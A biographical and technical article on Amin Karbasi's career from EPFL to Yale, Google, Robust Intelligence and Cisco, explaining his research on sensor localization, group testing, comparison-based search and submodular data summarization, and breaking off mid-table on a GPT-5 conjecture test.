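# Amin Karbasi: career and research from EPFL to Yale and Cisco

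## Posts, dates and awards

Amin Karbasi is a computer scientist who works on machine learning. On his homepage, *Amin Karbasi*, he gives his main post as vice president and chief AI scientist at Cisco, which makes networking and security equipment. He leads Foundation AI there, a research group that builds AI models for security work. He is also an adjunct professor in Stanford's department of Management Science and Engineering and a scientific board member at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley.

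As a doctoral student in Switzerland, Karbasi studied graphs, which are sets of points with links between some of the pairs, and how to recover hidden facts about them from few measurements. At Yale and Google he became known for algorithms that pick a small, representative subset from a large body of data. His recent work concerns the security of large language models, the AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text to predict and produce more of it. Much of that work is red teaming, which means testing a system by acting as an adversary to find its failures before others do.

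| Years | Institution | Post |
|---|---|---|
| to 2012 | EPFL, Lausanne | Master's student, then doctoral student |
| 2013–2014 | ETH Zurich | Postdoctoral researcher |
| from 2014 | Yale University | Assistant, later associate professor; has since left |
| from 2019 | Google | Staff research scientist, alongside Yale |
| by September 2024 | Robust Intelligence | Chief scientist |
| from September 2024 | Cisco | Senior director, later vice president and chief AI scientist |
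| current | Stanford University | Adjunct professor |

### Lausanne, Zurich and Yale

The doctorate is the most certain of Karbasi's early dates. His entry in the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a public database of who supervised whom, lists a 2012 PhD from EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, under Rüdiger Urbanke and Martin Vetterli. The thesis later won a prize from EPFL's computer science school.

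Sources disagree about his first degree. EPFL Alumni's *AI Conversation with award-winning Professor and Chief Science Officer Amin Karbasi* (2024), a notice for an event in New York, lists a bachelor's, master's and doctorate in computer science, all from EPFL between 2003 and 2012. ScholarLink's *Dr. Amin Karbasi*, a third-party profile for people applying to graduate school, dates the EPFL master's to 2007 and lists a 2004 bachelor's in electrical engineering without naming a university. These can't both be right. A bachelor's degree at EPFL takes three years, so a student who arrived in 2003 could not have finished one in 2004, and even a master's by 2007 would have been fast for someone who began a bachelor's in 2003. The dates suggest that his first degree came from another university. But ScholarLink is a careless source (its list of Karbasi's awards includes a "Chris Harshaw Brain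 Initiative Trainee Award", which looks like somebody else's), and the question stays open without a CV or a diploma record.

After his doctorate, Karbasi spent a year as a postdoctoral researcher at ETH Zurich, EPFL's sister institute, on a fellowship ETH gave him in 2013, according to the speaker biography in NYU's announcement of *Data Summarization at Scale*, a talk he gave early in his time at Yale. He joined Yale in 2014, in electrical engineering and computer science, and his title later included statistics and data science as well. He also belonged to the Yale Institute for Network Science and ran a laboratory called the Inference, Information and Decision Systems Group. The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists four of his Yale doctoral students: Marko Mitrovic and Mehraveh Salehi, who finished in 2020, and Lin Chen and Mingrui Zhang, who finished in 2021. The list may be incomplete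 because the database depends partly on submissions.

Google hired him as a staff research scientist in 2019, according to EPFL Alumni, and he kept his Yale post. *Amin Karbasi*, a conference listing from the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI institute, gives his jobs as associate professor at Yale and staff scientist at Google in New York. The biography under his name there belongs to another speaker, Anima Anandkumar of Caltech, so the listing is not a reliable source for further detail. His author page on Cisco's blog, also titled *Amin Karbasi*, lists his subjects at Google as large-scale optimization for AI models, the selection of training data, and privacy.

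It is unclear when Karbasi became an associate professor. ScholarLink gives him that rank from 2014, which is wrong, since Yale's alumni magazine called him an assistant professor when it reported his grants some years later. The student newspaper also called him an assistant professor in November 2021, though the reporter could easily have taken the title from an old web page.

How and when Karbasi left Yale is also unclear. Cisco's author page describes him as an associate professor "currently on leave". EPFL Alumni, in its notice for November 2024, wrote that he had held the post "until recently", but called him a Yale professor a few lines earlier. His homepage and Stanford profile both refer to his Yale post in the past tense. The simplest reading is that he went on leave and then left, in which case all of the biographies were correct when written. None of these pages gives the date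 he left.

### Robust Intelligence and its sale to Cisco

Robust Intelligence was a San Francisco company that sold software for finding and blocking the failures of AI models. On its recruiting page, the company names Yaron Singer and Kojin Oshiba as its founders and dates its founding to 2019, after years of research at Harvard. Singer was a professor of computer science there, and Oshiba had taken his graduate seminar as an undergraduate. The company's *We instill integrity in AI-based decision making* also lists the two under "Our Founders". Karbasi was the company's chief scientist, or chief science officer in some versions, and nothing from the company calls him a co-founder.

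The idea for the company came from Singer's doctoral years at Berkeley. Warner explains it through the example of a route planner in *A Robust Safeguard for Generative AI*, a history of the company published by Sequoia, its lead investor. The planner uses a machine learning model to predict how long each stretch of road will take, then runs an algorithm to find the fastest route. The algorithm uses the predictions as if they were exact. They never are, so their errors pass unchecked into the route calculation. Singer concluded that any business making decisions this way needed something to test and protect the model.

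The company's product had three parts. Before a customer deployed a model, AI Stress Testing ran hundreds of automatic tests on it to find hidden assumptions and inputs that made it fail. Once the model was in service, the AI Firewall filtered out data likely to cause a wrong prediction. The company designed the firewall to learn the weaknesses of the particular model it protected. AI Continuous Testing monitored the model's behaviour over time, warned the customer when it needed retraining and traced the causes of failures.

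JP Morgan Chase turned down a pilot in late 2019 because one of its engineers saw no need for the product. The travel company Expedia became the first customer in September 2020. Warner reports that the founders won the contract with a mock-up because the software did not exist yet. Seven of the twelve staff quit three months before delivery was due, but the remaining five shipped on time. Chase, Deloitte, Intuit and the US government later became customers.

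All of this concerned predictive models, such as one that estimates whether a traveller will book a particular hotel room. In January 2023 a large prospective client told Singer that its chief executive had come back from Davos talking about large language models and doubted that Robust Intelligence still had anything relevant to sell. Other customers froze their spending. Oshiba took two engineers and set out to build a firewall for generative models in six weeks, and within six months the whole company was working on it. This change made the company valuable to Cisco and set the agenda for the research Karbasi has published since.

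The public record does not show when Karbasi joined the company, and the biographies from Cisco, Stanford, EPFL Alumni and Karbasi himself give no date. It must have been before the sale in September 2024, because Cisco describes him as chief science officer "before the acquisition", and the order of posts on his homepage places it after Google. Warner's history, which runs from the founding to the sale, does not mention him. That fits a scientist who joined an existing company better than one who was there at the start, although an account built around two founders might leave out many important people. Karbasi's work on representative data is based on submodular optimization, the mathematics of choosing a set of items when each new item helps less than the one before, which Singer also worked on at Harvard.

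Cisco announced on 26 August 2024 that it planned to buy the company, in which it already owned a stake through its investment arm. The main argument for the purchase in Cisco's announcement, *Fortifying the future of Security for AI* (2024), is that Cisco's equipment already handled its customers' network traffic, so it could build the checks on AI models into products those customers had installed. The post names several threats the software was meant to reduce, including prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read; data poisoning, the corruption of the data a model learns from; and jailbreaking, phrasing a request so that the model drops its safety rules.

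A note at the top of the same post gives the completion date as 24 September 2024, while a later Cisco product page gives October. The note is better evidence because Cisco added it to the original announcement to mark the closing. Cisco's post gives no price. Warner writes that Singer accepted a $400 million bid after three other offers. As an investor in the company, Sequoia was in a position to know the price, but it also had reason to favor a high figure.

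Karbasi joined Cisco when it bought the company. In 2025 Cisco introduced Foundation AI as a team of AI and security specialists who had joined through the purchase. His first title at Cisco seems to have been senior director. The author page lists him as a senior director of data science with more than 150 papers at leading machine learning conferences, and his Stanford profile also lists him as a senior director. His homepage gives the higher title. The author page shows the old title above articles dated January 2025 to February 2026, but this is weak evidence that he still held it in February 2026, because staff biographies often go years without an update.

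### Research grants

Karbasi's homepage lists many awards without dates or sums, and mixes grants for future research with prizes for finished work. The grants from American government agencies are the most substantial, and four of them are for researchers early in their careers.

Karbasi's best-documented award is the Young Faculty Award from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA (2026) lists him as a 2016 recipient for a project called "Efficient Learning of Human Intent from Observations" and names Hava Siegelmann, a programme manager at the agency, as his mentor. Yale Alumni Magazine's *School of engineering and applied science* column put the award at $500,000. The money was for a computer program to teach many people at once to tell woodpeckers apart; Yale Scientific's *What Woodpeckers Can Teach Us* specifies three kinds.

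The birds were a test case. Karbasi wanted a program that, unlike most training software, would not give everybody the same lesson but would track each learner's progress and adapt its teaching to that person's abilities, interests and motives, hence the "human intent" in the title. DARPA officials thought the same method could train large numbers of people in other subjects. According to *Young Faculty Award*, DARPA's description of the scheme, the agency's long-term aim is to develop academics who will spend much of their careers on national security problems.

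The Air Force Office of Scientific Research gave Karbasi its Young Investigator Award, worth $450,000 over three years. An undated Yale Alumni Magazine column described the project as an attempt to find rigorous mathematical ways to define, measure and interpret big data. Part of it concerned deep neural networks, the many-layered models behind most modern AI. Karbasi told the magazine that there were a lot of guesses about why these networks work so well but no definitive answers. The size of the grant is little evidence of how the Air Force rated his proposal, because the amount appears to have been standard. Georgia Tech (2021) reported the same three-year, $450,000 grant for every winner in that year's class.

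The year and amount of Karbasi's award from the Navy's equivalent, the Office of Naval Research's Young Investigator Program, are not documented. For comparison, 25 winners shared $16.5 million in 2019, an average of $660,000 each, according to Sea Technology's *Office of Naval Research Honors 2019 Young Investigators*. The Office of Naval Research's *2019 ONR YIP Winners* reported more than 260 applicants, so roughly one in ten succeeded. Applicants that year had to have finished their doctorates within the previous seven years. Karbasi finished his in 2012, so if the same rule applied in other years, he could not have won much later than 2019.

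The fourth is a CAREER award from the National Science Foundation, the main American funder of basic research outside medicine. These grants go to junior faculty who combine research with teaching. His homepage doesn't list the award's year, amount or project. The DARPA and Air Force grants alone total $950,000.

He also lists three company-funded awards: an Amazon Research Award, a Google Faculty Research Award and a Microsoft Azure Research Award. ScholarLink dates the Amazon award to 2018, though that date may be unreliable; the other two are undated. The same list includes, without details, a Grainger award from the National Academy of Engineering, an innovation award from Yale and a research fellowship linked to the Simons Institute's programmes.

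### Prizes

Two of the prizes were for specific research. His EPFL thesis won the Patrick Denantes Memorial Prize in 2013. He also won second place in the 2021 Bell Labs Prize, worth $50,000, as Yale Daily News' *Yalies Amin Karbasi and Mehraveh Salehi win second place in the Bell Labs Prize* reported. He shared it with Salehi, his former doctoral student, for a method of mapping individual brains. That competition judges proposals, so the award is something between a grant and a prize for finished work.

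The rest are for conference papers, and here the older NYU biography is more exact than the homepage. It lists best student paper awards from ACM SIGMETRICS, a conference on measuring computer systems, in 2010; ICASSP, on signal processing, in 2011; the data storage committee of the engineering society IEEE in 2013; and AISTATS, on AI and statistics, in 2015. Karbasi was on the Yale faculty by 2015, so the student behind the AISTATS award was presumably a co-author. The homepage also counts ISIT, the main conference on information theory, among his paper awards, without mentioning that he was a runner-up there in 2010. It adds two newer awards, from the medical imaging conference MICCAI and from GRAIL, a meeting on the use of graphs in biomedical images.

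## Doctoral research at EPFL: sensors, faulty parts and search

Karbasi wrote his thesis, *Graph-Based Information Processing*, under Urbanke and Vetterli and defended it on 19 October 2012. It won the Denantes prize for the best PhD thesis in EPFL's School of Computer and Communication Sciences, according to NYU.

Before he turned to selecting data, Karbasi used graphs to study how to locate the nodes, or points, of a network, find the faulty ones, and get from one node to another quickly. The measurements in all three problems are crude. They show only whether two radios detect each other, whether a test is positive or negative, or which of two pictures a user prefers.

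The thesis's subtitle is "Scaling Laws and Applications". A scaling law describes how fast error or the work required grows with the size of the network. That rate can be a poor guide to any particular network, and some of the guarantees below only become useful when the network is enormous.

### Locating sensors

If an aeroplane drops thousands of small sensors over a field, their readings are useless unless somebody knows where each one landed. Satellite positioning could locate them, but it adds cost and fails indoors. Each sensor can detect only which others are within range of its radio. A few sensors, called anchors, have known positions.

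HOP-TERRAIN, an algorithm that Savarese and colleagues had introduced some years earlier, lets every sensor work out its own position from this. Each anchor broadcasts its position with a hop count of one. Sensors that receive the message store both and rebroadcast the position with a count of two, and the count rises by one with each further rebroadcast. A sensor that already has a count for that anchor ignores the message unless the new count is lower. Each sensor ends up with the smallest number of radio hops from it to every anchor.

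The sensor then multiplies each hop count by the radio range R. If R is 50 metres, the estimated distance to an anchor three hops away is 150 metres. The estimate is never too short, because no hop can be longer than R.

In the last step, the sensor solves for its position without any more radio messages. In a plane, a known distance from an anchor puts the sensor somewhere on a circle, and three such circles fix a point. Since the estimated distances are too long, the circles overlap in a patch instead of meeting at a point. The sensor subtracts each circle's equation from the next, which cancels the squared unknowns and leaves linear equations. It then takes the least-squares solution, the position with the smallest total squared error in those equations.

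Karbasi's contribution, with Sewoong Oh, was a proof that the method works. Karbasi and Oh (2011), in *Robust Localization from Incomplete Local Information*, considered n sensors in a square with sides of length 1. They showed that, with probability at least 1 − 1/n⁴, every sensor's estimate lies within this distance of its true position:

R_HOP/R + 24R, where R_HOP = 12 × √(12 log n / (α(n − 2)))

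Here α is the chance that two sensors at the limit of radio range detect each other. An earlier paper on the same analysis won a best paper award at SIGMETRICS, according to EPFL's *Best Paper Award at ACM Sigmetrics 2010 for IC PhD student*.

As the radio range R increases, the first term shrinks and the second, 24R, grows. The first term comes from detours, since short-range radios give each sensor few neighbours and the chain of hops to an anchor zigzags. The second comes from counting in whole hops, which rounds distances up, more coarsely when the range is longer.

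The scaling law comes from letting the range R shrink as the number of sensors n grows. Suppose R is C × √(log n / n) for some constant C. As n grows, the rounding term vanishes and the detour term approaches a value inversely proportional to C, so a large enough C makes the error as small as the designer likes. Random networks start to become connected at a range of this order, and the problem makes no sense below that range, so the sensors need only a constant multiple of the minimum. An earlier guarantee for a centralized method required each sensor's number of neighbours to grow in proportion to n, whereas here it grows only with log n.

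The constants are poor, though. For 5,000 sensors, the size of one of the paper's simulations, R_HOP is about 1.7 even with perfect detection. The theorem requires R to be larger than that, but the diagonal of the square is only 1.4. The formula needs about 300 million sensors to guarantee an error smaller than the side of the square. The algorithm does much better in simulation. With 200 sensors and three anchors, where neighbours could also measure the distance between them, Karbasi and Oh found an average error of 0.075, about half the radio range.

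The proof assumes that sensors are scattered uniformly at random over a convex area. It would fail for a field with a lake in the middle, because the hops would have to go round the water and the hop count would overstate the distance however many sensors there were. The network must also be connected, since an isolated sensor has no hop counts. The anchors must not lie close to a line, or a point and its mirror image would be almost equally far from all of them. If the anchors are placed at random, the proof requires on the order of log n of them to rule this out. Three are enough if the designer puts them at corners of the square, but the bound doubles.

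In *Calibration Using Matrix Completion with Application to Ultrasound Tomography*, Parhizkar, Karbasi and colleagues (2010) addressed the opposite gap in the data, where the distances between neighbouring sensors are missing. The sensors in a ring-shaped ultrasound scanner sit slightly off a perfect circle, and the travel times of sound give the distances only between sensors that are far apart. They filled in the missing distances with matrix completion, which uses the regular structure of a table of squared distances. The method needs a uniform medium, such as water, inside the ring. A conference paper on it won one of six student awards from 659 candidate papers, according to EPFL's *ICASSP 2011 Best Student Paper Awards*.

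### Finding faulty parts

Group testing means finding a few defective items in a large set by testing pools of items together. A pool tests positive if it contains at least one defective item. If exactly one of 1,000 items is defective, testing 500 of them together shows which half contains it. Each further test roughly halves the number of candidates, so finding the defective item takes at most ten tests. Testing the items one at a time could take 999.

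In that example each pool depends on the previous result, but the thesis is about non-adaptive testing, in which the tester fixes every pool in advance. Ten tests are still enough to find a single fault. If the items are numbered from 0 to 999 in binary, which takes ten digits, the first pool contains every item whose first digit is 1, the second every item whose second digit is 1, and so on. The ten results, written in order with 1 for positive and 0 for negative, are the faulty item's number in binary.

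Two faults would garble that number, so the pools need a stronger property. Let d be the largest number of items that may be faulty. For every sound item and every possible set of d faulty ones, some pool must contain the sound item and none of the faulty ones. That pool tests negative, which shows that the item is sound. Any item that appears in no negative pool is faulty. For n items, the best known random designs need on the order of d² log(n/d) pools.

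In a computer network, a packet tests all the links on its route at once, because it gets lost if any of them is congested. But a tester can't send a packet through an arbitrary set of links. In *Graph-Constrained Group Testing* (2010), Cheraghchi, Karbasi and colleagues therefore required each pool to consist of the nodes or links along a path in the graph. They built the pools from random walks, in which a packet hops to a randomly chosen neighbour at each step and, after a set number of steps, returns by the same route. If it doesn't come back, at least one link on the route is congested.

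They proved that the following number of tests is enough to identify every faulty item:

O(d² T(n)² log(n/d))

As before, n is the number of items and d the largest number that may be faulty. T(n) is the graph's mixing time, the number of steps after which a random walk's position hardly depends on where it started. The O means "up to a constant factor".

The bound comes from the chance that a single walk is useful, meaning that it visits a given sound node and misses all d faulty ones. For a walk of the right length, this probability is at least about 1/(dT²). There are roughly exp(d log(n/d)) combinations of one sound node and d faulty ones. To cover them all, the number of walks multiplied by 1/(dT²) has to exceed d log(n/d), and rearranging gives the formula.

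Poorly connected graphs have a larger T and so need more tests. If two dense clusters have a single link between them, a walk that starts in one will usually stay there for a long time. It keeps revisiting the same nodes, so each walk separates fewer sound items from faulty ones. In a complete graph, where every node is linked to every other, T is 1 and the bound is the same as for ordinary group testing. For random graphs with enough links, and for expanders, which are graphs designed to have no bottlenecks, T grows like log n and the bound becomes d² log³ n.

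Cheraghchi and colleagues describe this as substantially similar to testing without the constraint. That is fair for how the number of tests grows, but the extra factor of log² n is about 48 when n is 1,000. With two faults, d² log³ n is then about 1,300 before any constant factor, which is more than testing every node separately. The number of tests falls by a factor of roughly d if the pools only have to identify one particular faulty set with high probability, instead of every possible set.

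Some of the extra tests seem to be due to the random walks rather than the constraint itself. *Unconstraining graph-constrained group testing* (2018) simulated another way of drawing connected pools. On many graphs, this method needed about as many tests as unconstrained testing, and it clearly beat the random walks on a fat-tree, a layout common in data centres.

The theorem also requires every node to have many links, at least on the order of dT², and all nodes to have roughly the same number. If all of a node's neighbours could be faulty, a walk could hardly reach it without hitting a fault, and no test would show that it works. The requirement rules out chains, rings and grids, as well as the sparse radio networks in the first part of the thesis, even though sensor networks were one of the paper's main motivations. In those radio networks, a walk needs at least 1/R steps to cross the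 square, so T² grows at least as fast as n/log n, while each sensor has only about log n neighbours.

Cheraghchi and colleagues believed they were the first to formalize the problem, although the survey *Group Testing* (2019) mentions an earlier model for the special case of items along a line. An early version of their paper appeared at ISIT in 2010 and was presumably the paper that made Karbasi a runner-up for the student paper award there.

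### Searching by comparison

Someone looking for a face in a photo database may be unable to describe it, yet can easily tell which of two photos looks more like it. In comparison-based search, the user sees two objects and picks the one closer to the target. The user then compares that object with a new one, and this continues until the target appears. Choosing the new objects is difficult because the search is slow if they are all close to the current object and never converges on the target if they are all far away.

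The same difficulty arises when people pass messages through a social network. *Information Dynamics in the Networked World* describes experiments in the 1960s and 1970s in which participants found chains of acquaintances from Nebraska to Boston. The chains were short, and *Search and Congestion in Complex Networks* points out that people found them without knowing the structure of the whole network. Networks of this kind are called small worlds. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg modelled one as a grid in which each node has links to its neighbours and a random shortcut, with distant shortcuts less likely than near ones. Each node passes the message to whichever contact is closest to the target. With the right distribution of shortcuts, delivery takes on the order of log² n steps.

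In *From Small-World Networks to Comparison-Based Search*, Karbasi, Ioannidis and Massoulié (2011) treated each proposal from the database as a shortcut in a network. When the user rejects a proposal, the database draws another. Similarly, when a shortcut doesn't help a message, the message moves to a neighbouring node and tries the shortcut there. Because these processes are nearly the same, Karbasi and his colleagues proved the same bound for both problems.

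Their rule allows for some objects being more popular than others. The chance of proposing an object is proportional to its popularity, divided by the total popularity of everything at least as close to the current object. Nearby and popular objects come up most often, with an occasional long jump. The expected number of proposals is then at most:

6 c³ × H × H_max

H is the entropy of the targets, roughly the average number of yes/no questions an ideal questioner would need if the user could say whether the target was in any given set. It is about 10 for 1,000 equally popular objects, as in the halving example. H_max is the corresponding number for the least popular object. The doubling constant c measures how the objects are spread out. Doubling the radius of a ball around any object multiplies the total popularity of the objects inside it by at most c. For objects spread evenly over a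 plane, c is 4, and in a cube it is 8.

For a million equally popular objects in a plane, the bound is about 153,000 proposals. For 1,024 objects it is 38,400, far more than it would take to show the user every object in turn. Karbasi and colleagues also constructed cases in which no strategy can average fewer than H(c − 1)/(2 log c) proposals. Some dependence on both entropy and c is therefore unavoidable, but the two bounds are far apart. They also proved that finding the best possible set of shortcuts is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method exists unless a central conjecture of computer science is false, so they did not look for it.

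The guarantee assumes that similarity behaves like a distance and that the user always picks the closer object. The basic algorithm also requires the distances and popularities in advance. A second algorithm learns what it needs from past searches and comes arbitrarily close to the same bound in the long run, if every object is sometimes a target. Earlier work on comparison search did not assume distances, but it assumed that all objects were equally popular.

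The bound is also of little use when c is large. If objects differ evenly along ten independent features, c is about 2¹⁰, so c³ alone is about a billion.

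## Choosing representative data at ETH Zurich, Yale and Google

At ETH Zurich, Karbasi turned from searching a collection to summarizing one. The task is to pick a small number of items that represent the rest, such as 100 photographs from a million. There are about 10⁴⁴² ways to choose those 100, so no computer can try them all.

His main partners were Andreas Krause, a professor at ETH, and Krause's doctoral student Baharan Mirzasoleiman. In *Big Data Summarization Using Submodular Functions*, the thesis that came out of this work, Mirzasoleiman (2017) thanked Karbasi for "long-lasting collaborations, and career advice". Yaron Singer, who later co-founded Robust Intelligence, examined the thesis and was also one of Mirzasoleiman's co-authors. He and Karbasi therefore shared a close colleague well before they worked at the same company.

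### Submodular functions and greedy selection

To compare possible summaries, a computer needs a function f that gives every set of items a score. The function is submodular if an item adds less to a set the more the set already holds. Formally, for any set A contained in a larger set B, and any item i outside B:

f(A ∪ {i}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {i}) − f(B)

The symbol ∪ {i} means "with i added", so each side is the gain from adding i. The function is monotone if adding an item never lowers the score.

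A set of news articles can be scored by the number of different topics it covers. In an example with three articles, P covers topics 1, 2, 3 and 4, Q covers 1, 2 and 5, and R covers 3, 4 and 6. Q adds three topics if it is chosen first but only one if P is already in the set.

Greedy selection repeatedly adds the item with the largest gain until it has k items. If k is 2, it first takes P, which covers four topics, and then Q or R, which adds one more. The best pair, Q and R, covers all six topics, so greedy selection reaches 83% of the best score.

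Finding the best set is NP-hard in general, but Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that greedy selection reaches at least 1 − 1/e of the best score, about 63%, if the function is submodular, monotone and never negative. At any step, adding all k items of the best set would close the gap between the current score and the best one. Because of diminishing returns, at least one of those items must close at least 1/k of the gap by itself, and the greedy choice gains at least as much. After k steps, no more than (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original gap is left, which is less than 1/e.

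However, this approach takes a lot of computation. Each of the k steps checks up to n items, so the method needs about nk evaluations of the score, or 100 million for the photographs. A single evaluation can also be slow if it requires comparing a photograph with the whole collection.

An old shortcut, lazy greedy, uses the fact that an item's gain can only shrink as the set grows, so last round's gain is an upper limit on this round's. The algorithm first rechecks the item with the highest old gain. If that item's new gain is still higher than every other item's old gain, the algorithm can add it without rechecking the rest. Lazy greedy finds the same set and is usually much faster, but nobody has proved how much time it saves.

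### Stochastic-Greedy

Mirzasoleiman, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2014), in *Lazier Than Lazy Greedy*, introduced an algorithm that looks at only a random sample of the remaining items at each step and adds the best item in the sample. Karbasi and Krause were among the authors. The sample size is:

(n/k) × ln(1/ε)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and ε is the loss of quality the user will accept. The k steps take n × ln(1/ε) evaluations in total, however large k is. With n = 1,000,000, k = 100 and ε = 0.1, each sample has about 23,000 items and the run takes about 2.3 million evaluations, compared with about 100 million for plain greedy selection.

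A sample of this size has roughly a 1 − ε chance of including at least one of the k items in the best set. A random item from the best set closes, on average, at least 1/k of the gap, and the best item in the sample does at least as well. The expected final score is therefore at least 1 − 1/e − ε of the best possible. For ε = 0.1 that is 53%, though the proof supports 59% before the bound is loosened to give the simpler formula.

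The 43-fold saving in this example overstates the practical gain, because people were already using lazy greedy. The saving also depends on k, and would be only about fourfold for k = 10. Still, Stochastic-Greedy came very close to lazy greedy's score with far fewer evaluations on three datasets: 10,000 tiny images, 5,875 voice measurements from people with Parkinson's disease, and a water network with 12,527 nodes. On 50,000 images, Mirzasoleiman and colleagues could not run lazy greedy.

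The software library *Submodlib* (2022) includes a method that combines the two shortcuts by applying lazy greedy to each random sample. This method was the fastest of four in a small test on 500 artificial data points, followed by Stochastic-Greedy. *A brief note on submodular optimization* (2025) still uses lazy and stochastic greedy as its two examples of how to speed up greedy selection.

Stochastic-Greedy's guarantee holds only on average, so an unlucky run can fall below it. In *Submodular Maximization in Clean Linear Time*, Li, Feldman and colleagues (2020) gave an algorithm that uses no randomness. Moran Feldman, of the University of Haifa, is another of Karbasi's regular co-authors. The algorithm scans the data once to roughly estimate the best possible score, then uses that to set thresholds for which items to add. It always reaches at least 1 − 1/e − ε of the best possible score,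 in time proportional to n/ε. For small ε, this grows faster than Stochastic-Greedy's n × ln(1/ε), so the algorithm needs more evaluations. Alan Kuhnle independently found a similar algorithm.

Li and colleagues also proved that algorithms for this problem can't get much faster. When k is fixed, the number of evaluations needed to guarantee any constant fraction of the best score grows at least in proportion to n.

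### Sieve-Streaming

These methods need continuous access to the whole collection, which is impossible when a stream of posts or video is too large to store. Badanidiyuru, Mirzasoleiman, Karbasi and Krause (2014) developed an algorithm that reads each item once and immediately keeps or discards it.

If the best possible score, OPT, were known in advance, Sieve-Streaming would keep every item that adds at least OPT/(2k) to the score, until it had k items. That threshold is half the average contribution of an item in the best set. If the summary fills up, its k items add at least OPT/(2k) each, so it scores at least OPT/2. If it doesn't fill up, each item of the best set that the algorithm rejected would add less than OPT/(2k). Together they would add less than OPT/2, so the summary must already score at least OPT/2.

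In practice OPT is unknown, so the algorithm builds many summaries in parallel, each with a different threshold, and returns the best one. If the best single item so far scores Δ, then OPT is at least Δ, and the algorithm tries guesses for OPT from Δ to 2kΔ, each 1 + ε times the previous one. For k = 100 and ε = 0.1, this takes about 56 summaries, which together hold at most 5,600 items however long the stream is. Because the thresholds are only approximately right, the guarantee is 1/2 − ε instead of 1/2.

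Sieve-Streaming needs up to 56 evaluations for each new item, or 56 million for a million items. That is about 24 times as many as Stochastic-Greedy needs, so Sieve-Streaming makes sense mainly when the data won't fit in memory. It should usually need fewer, since a full summary needs no further evaluations. *Streaming Submodular Maximization*, the paper that introduced the algorithm, reports that it ran about 100 times faster than previous work on millions of data points, with practically the same score.

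*Submodular Streaming in All Its Glory* (Kazemi, Mitrovic and colleagues, 2019) cites a proof that no one-pass algorithm can guarantee more than one half if its memory is much smaller than n/k and it only scores sets of at most k items. Karbasi developed the paper's version of the algorithm with his Yale group and two Google researchers in Zurich. It drops any summary whose threshold is too low given the best score so far, which removes a factor of log k from the memory required.

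### GreeDi

*Distributed Submodular Maximization* (Mirzasoleiman, Karbasi and colleagues, 2014) presents GreeDi, a two-round method for choosing k items from a collection spread over m machines. In the first round, each machine runs greedy selection on its own share and picks k items. If each picked only k/m, they might all choose the same kind of item, such as pictures of sunsets. In the second round, GreeDi pools the mk candidates and runs greedy selection on them. It returns either the resulting set or the best single machine's set, whichever scores higher.

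GreeDi's worst-case guarantee is poor, only (1 − 1/e) divided by the smaller of m and k. The true worst case is somewhat better, but *The Power of Randomization* (2015) describes a way of placing items on machines that limits GreeDi to about 1/√k of the best score. Such arrangements are unlikely to arise by chance. Two other groups proved that if the items are assigned to machines at random, GreeDi reaches on average at least half of greedy selection's guarantee, or about 32% of the best score.

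The largest experiment used 80 million tiny images, from which GreeDi had to choose 64 exemplars. Each image was assigned to the exemplar it most resembled, and a set of exemplars scored higher when the average difference between images and their exemplars was smaller. Mirzasoleiman and colleagues split the collection at random into 8,000 shares of 10,000 images and processed them on ten quad-core computers. No share took more than two and a half hours. In the second round, GreeDi chose from 512,000 candidates, using 10,000 random images to estimate the score.

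For these numbers, the worst-case guarantee is only 1%. GreeDi did much better than the simpler distributed methods, but there was no ordinary greedy result for all 80 million images to compare it with. In smaller image experiments, it scored about 98% as high as ordinary greedy selection. In a test on 45.8 million visits to Yahoo's front page, the speed at first rose almost in proportion to the number of machines, then levelled off as the second round took up most of the time.

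### When the score is not submodular

All these guarantees fail if items are worth more together than separately. Feldman and Karbasi (2025), in *Gödel Test*, give the example of a left shoe and a right shoe. Each has little value alone, so greedy selection may never pick both.

Greedy selection's guarantee weakens as the score departs further from diminishing returns. Researchers measure this departure with a number γ between 0 and 1, such that the separate gains of any group of items add up to at least γ times their joint gain. For monotone scores, the guarantee becomes 1 − e^(−γ), which is the usual 63% when γ is 1, 39% when γ is 0.5 and zero when γ is 0, as with shoes that are worthless singly.

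A high score is also useless if it measures the wrong thing. The image experiments compared raw pixel values, so two pictures of the same dog against different backgrounds could count as very different.

### Maps of individual brains

At Yale, Karbasi, Mehraveh Salehi and two professors of biomedical imaging, Dustin Scheinost and Todd Constable, used exemplars to map brains. A functional MRI scan records how oxygen levels change in each small patch of the brain. Exemplar selection compares these signals, picks k patches as exemplars and assigns every other patch to the exemplar whose signal is most like its own. The resulting k groups form the regions of the map. The method can use one person's scan alone, so the map can differ from person to person, whereas earlier researchers had, in Salehi's words, built "one atlas to … explain everyone".

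The team used data from more than 700 people, according to Yale Alumni Magazine, and said the maps could predict a person's sex, the task they were doing in the scanner and their fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. Yale Daily News reported that the researchers could identify individuals from their brain images with 99% accuracy and that the maps revealed the task about 97% of the time. Neither account gives the number of tasks, so the 97% figure is hard to judge. A random guess would be right half the time with two tasks but only a tenth of the time with ten. It is also unclear whether the 99% figure covers all the participants.

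The task result seems to conflict with earlier evidence that maps from resting and task scans are highly similar. *Brain network overlap as a predictor of depressive symptoms*, which divided each participant's cortex into 213 regions by a different method, relies on that evidence. Both findings could be right, since two maps may agree almost everywhere and still differ in a few places that reliably identify the task.

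The project began in 2017 and took second place among more than a hundred applicants for the 2021 Bell Labs Prize. Karbasi called Salehi "the link that made the whole thing possible". She had begun her doctorate on a subject that didn't interest her, then looked around the lab for one that did. Karbasi advised students to learn as much as they could about different fields, and told the newspaper that the usual advice to specialize heavily was "a mistake".

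### Testing GPT-5 on new conjectures

In September 2025 Feldman and Karbasi tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5 could do original mathematics in their own field. They wrote five conjectures that they thought a strong student could settle within a day. They gave the model each conjecture with one or two relevant papers, but no hints or expected answers.

| Problem | What Feldman and Karbasi expected | What GPT-5 produced |
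|---|---|---|
| 1. Maximize the sum of a monotone and a non-monotone score | At least 1 − 1/e of the first part plus 1/e of the second | A nearly correct proof |
| 2. Get within ε of the best score while exceeding the constraint as little as possible | An excess that shrinks as constraints become more general | A nearly correct proof of a different bound |
| 3. Maximize a continuous, weakly submodular score | A guarantee of 1 − e^(−γ) | A correct proof in general, with a needless restriction |
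| 4. Maximize a weakly submodular score that is only partly monotone | A better guarantee than the known one | Known results, then a wrong proof |
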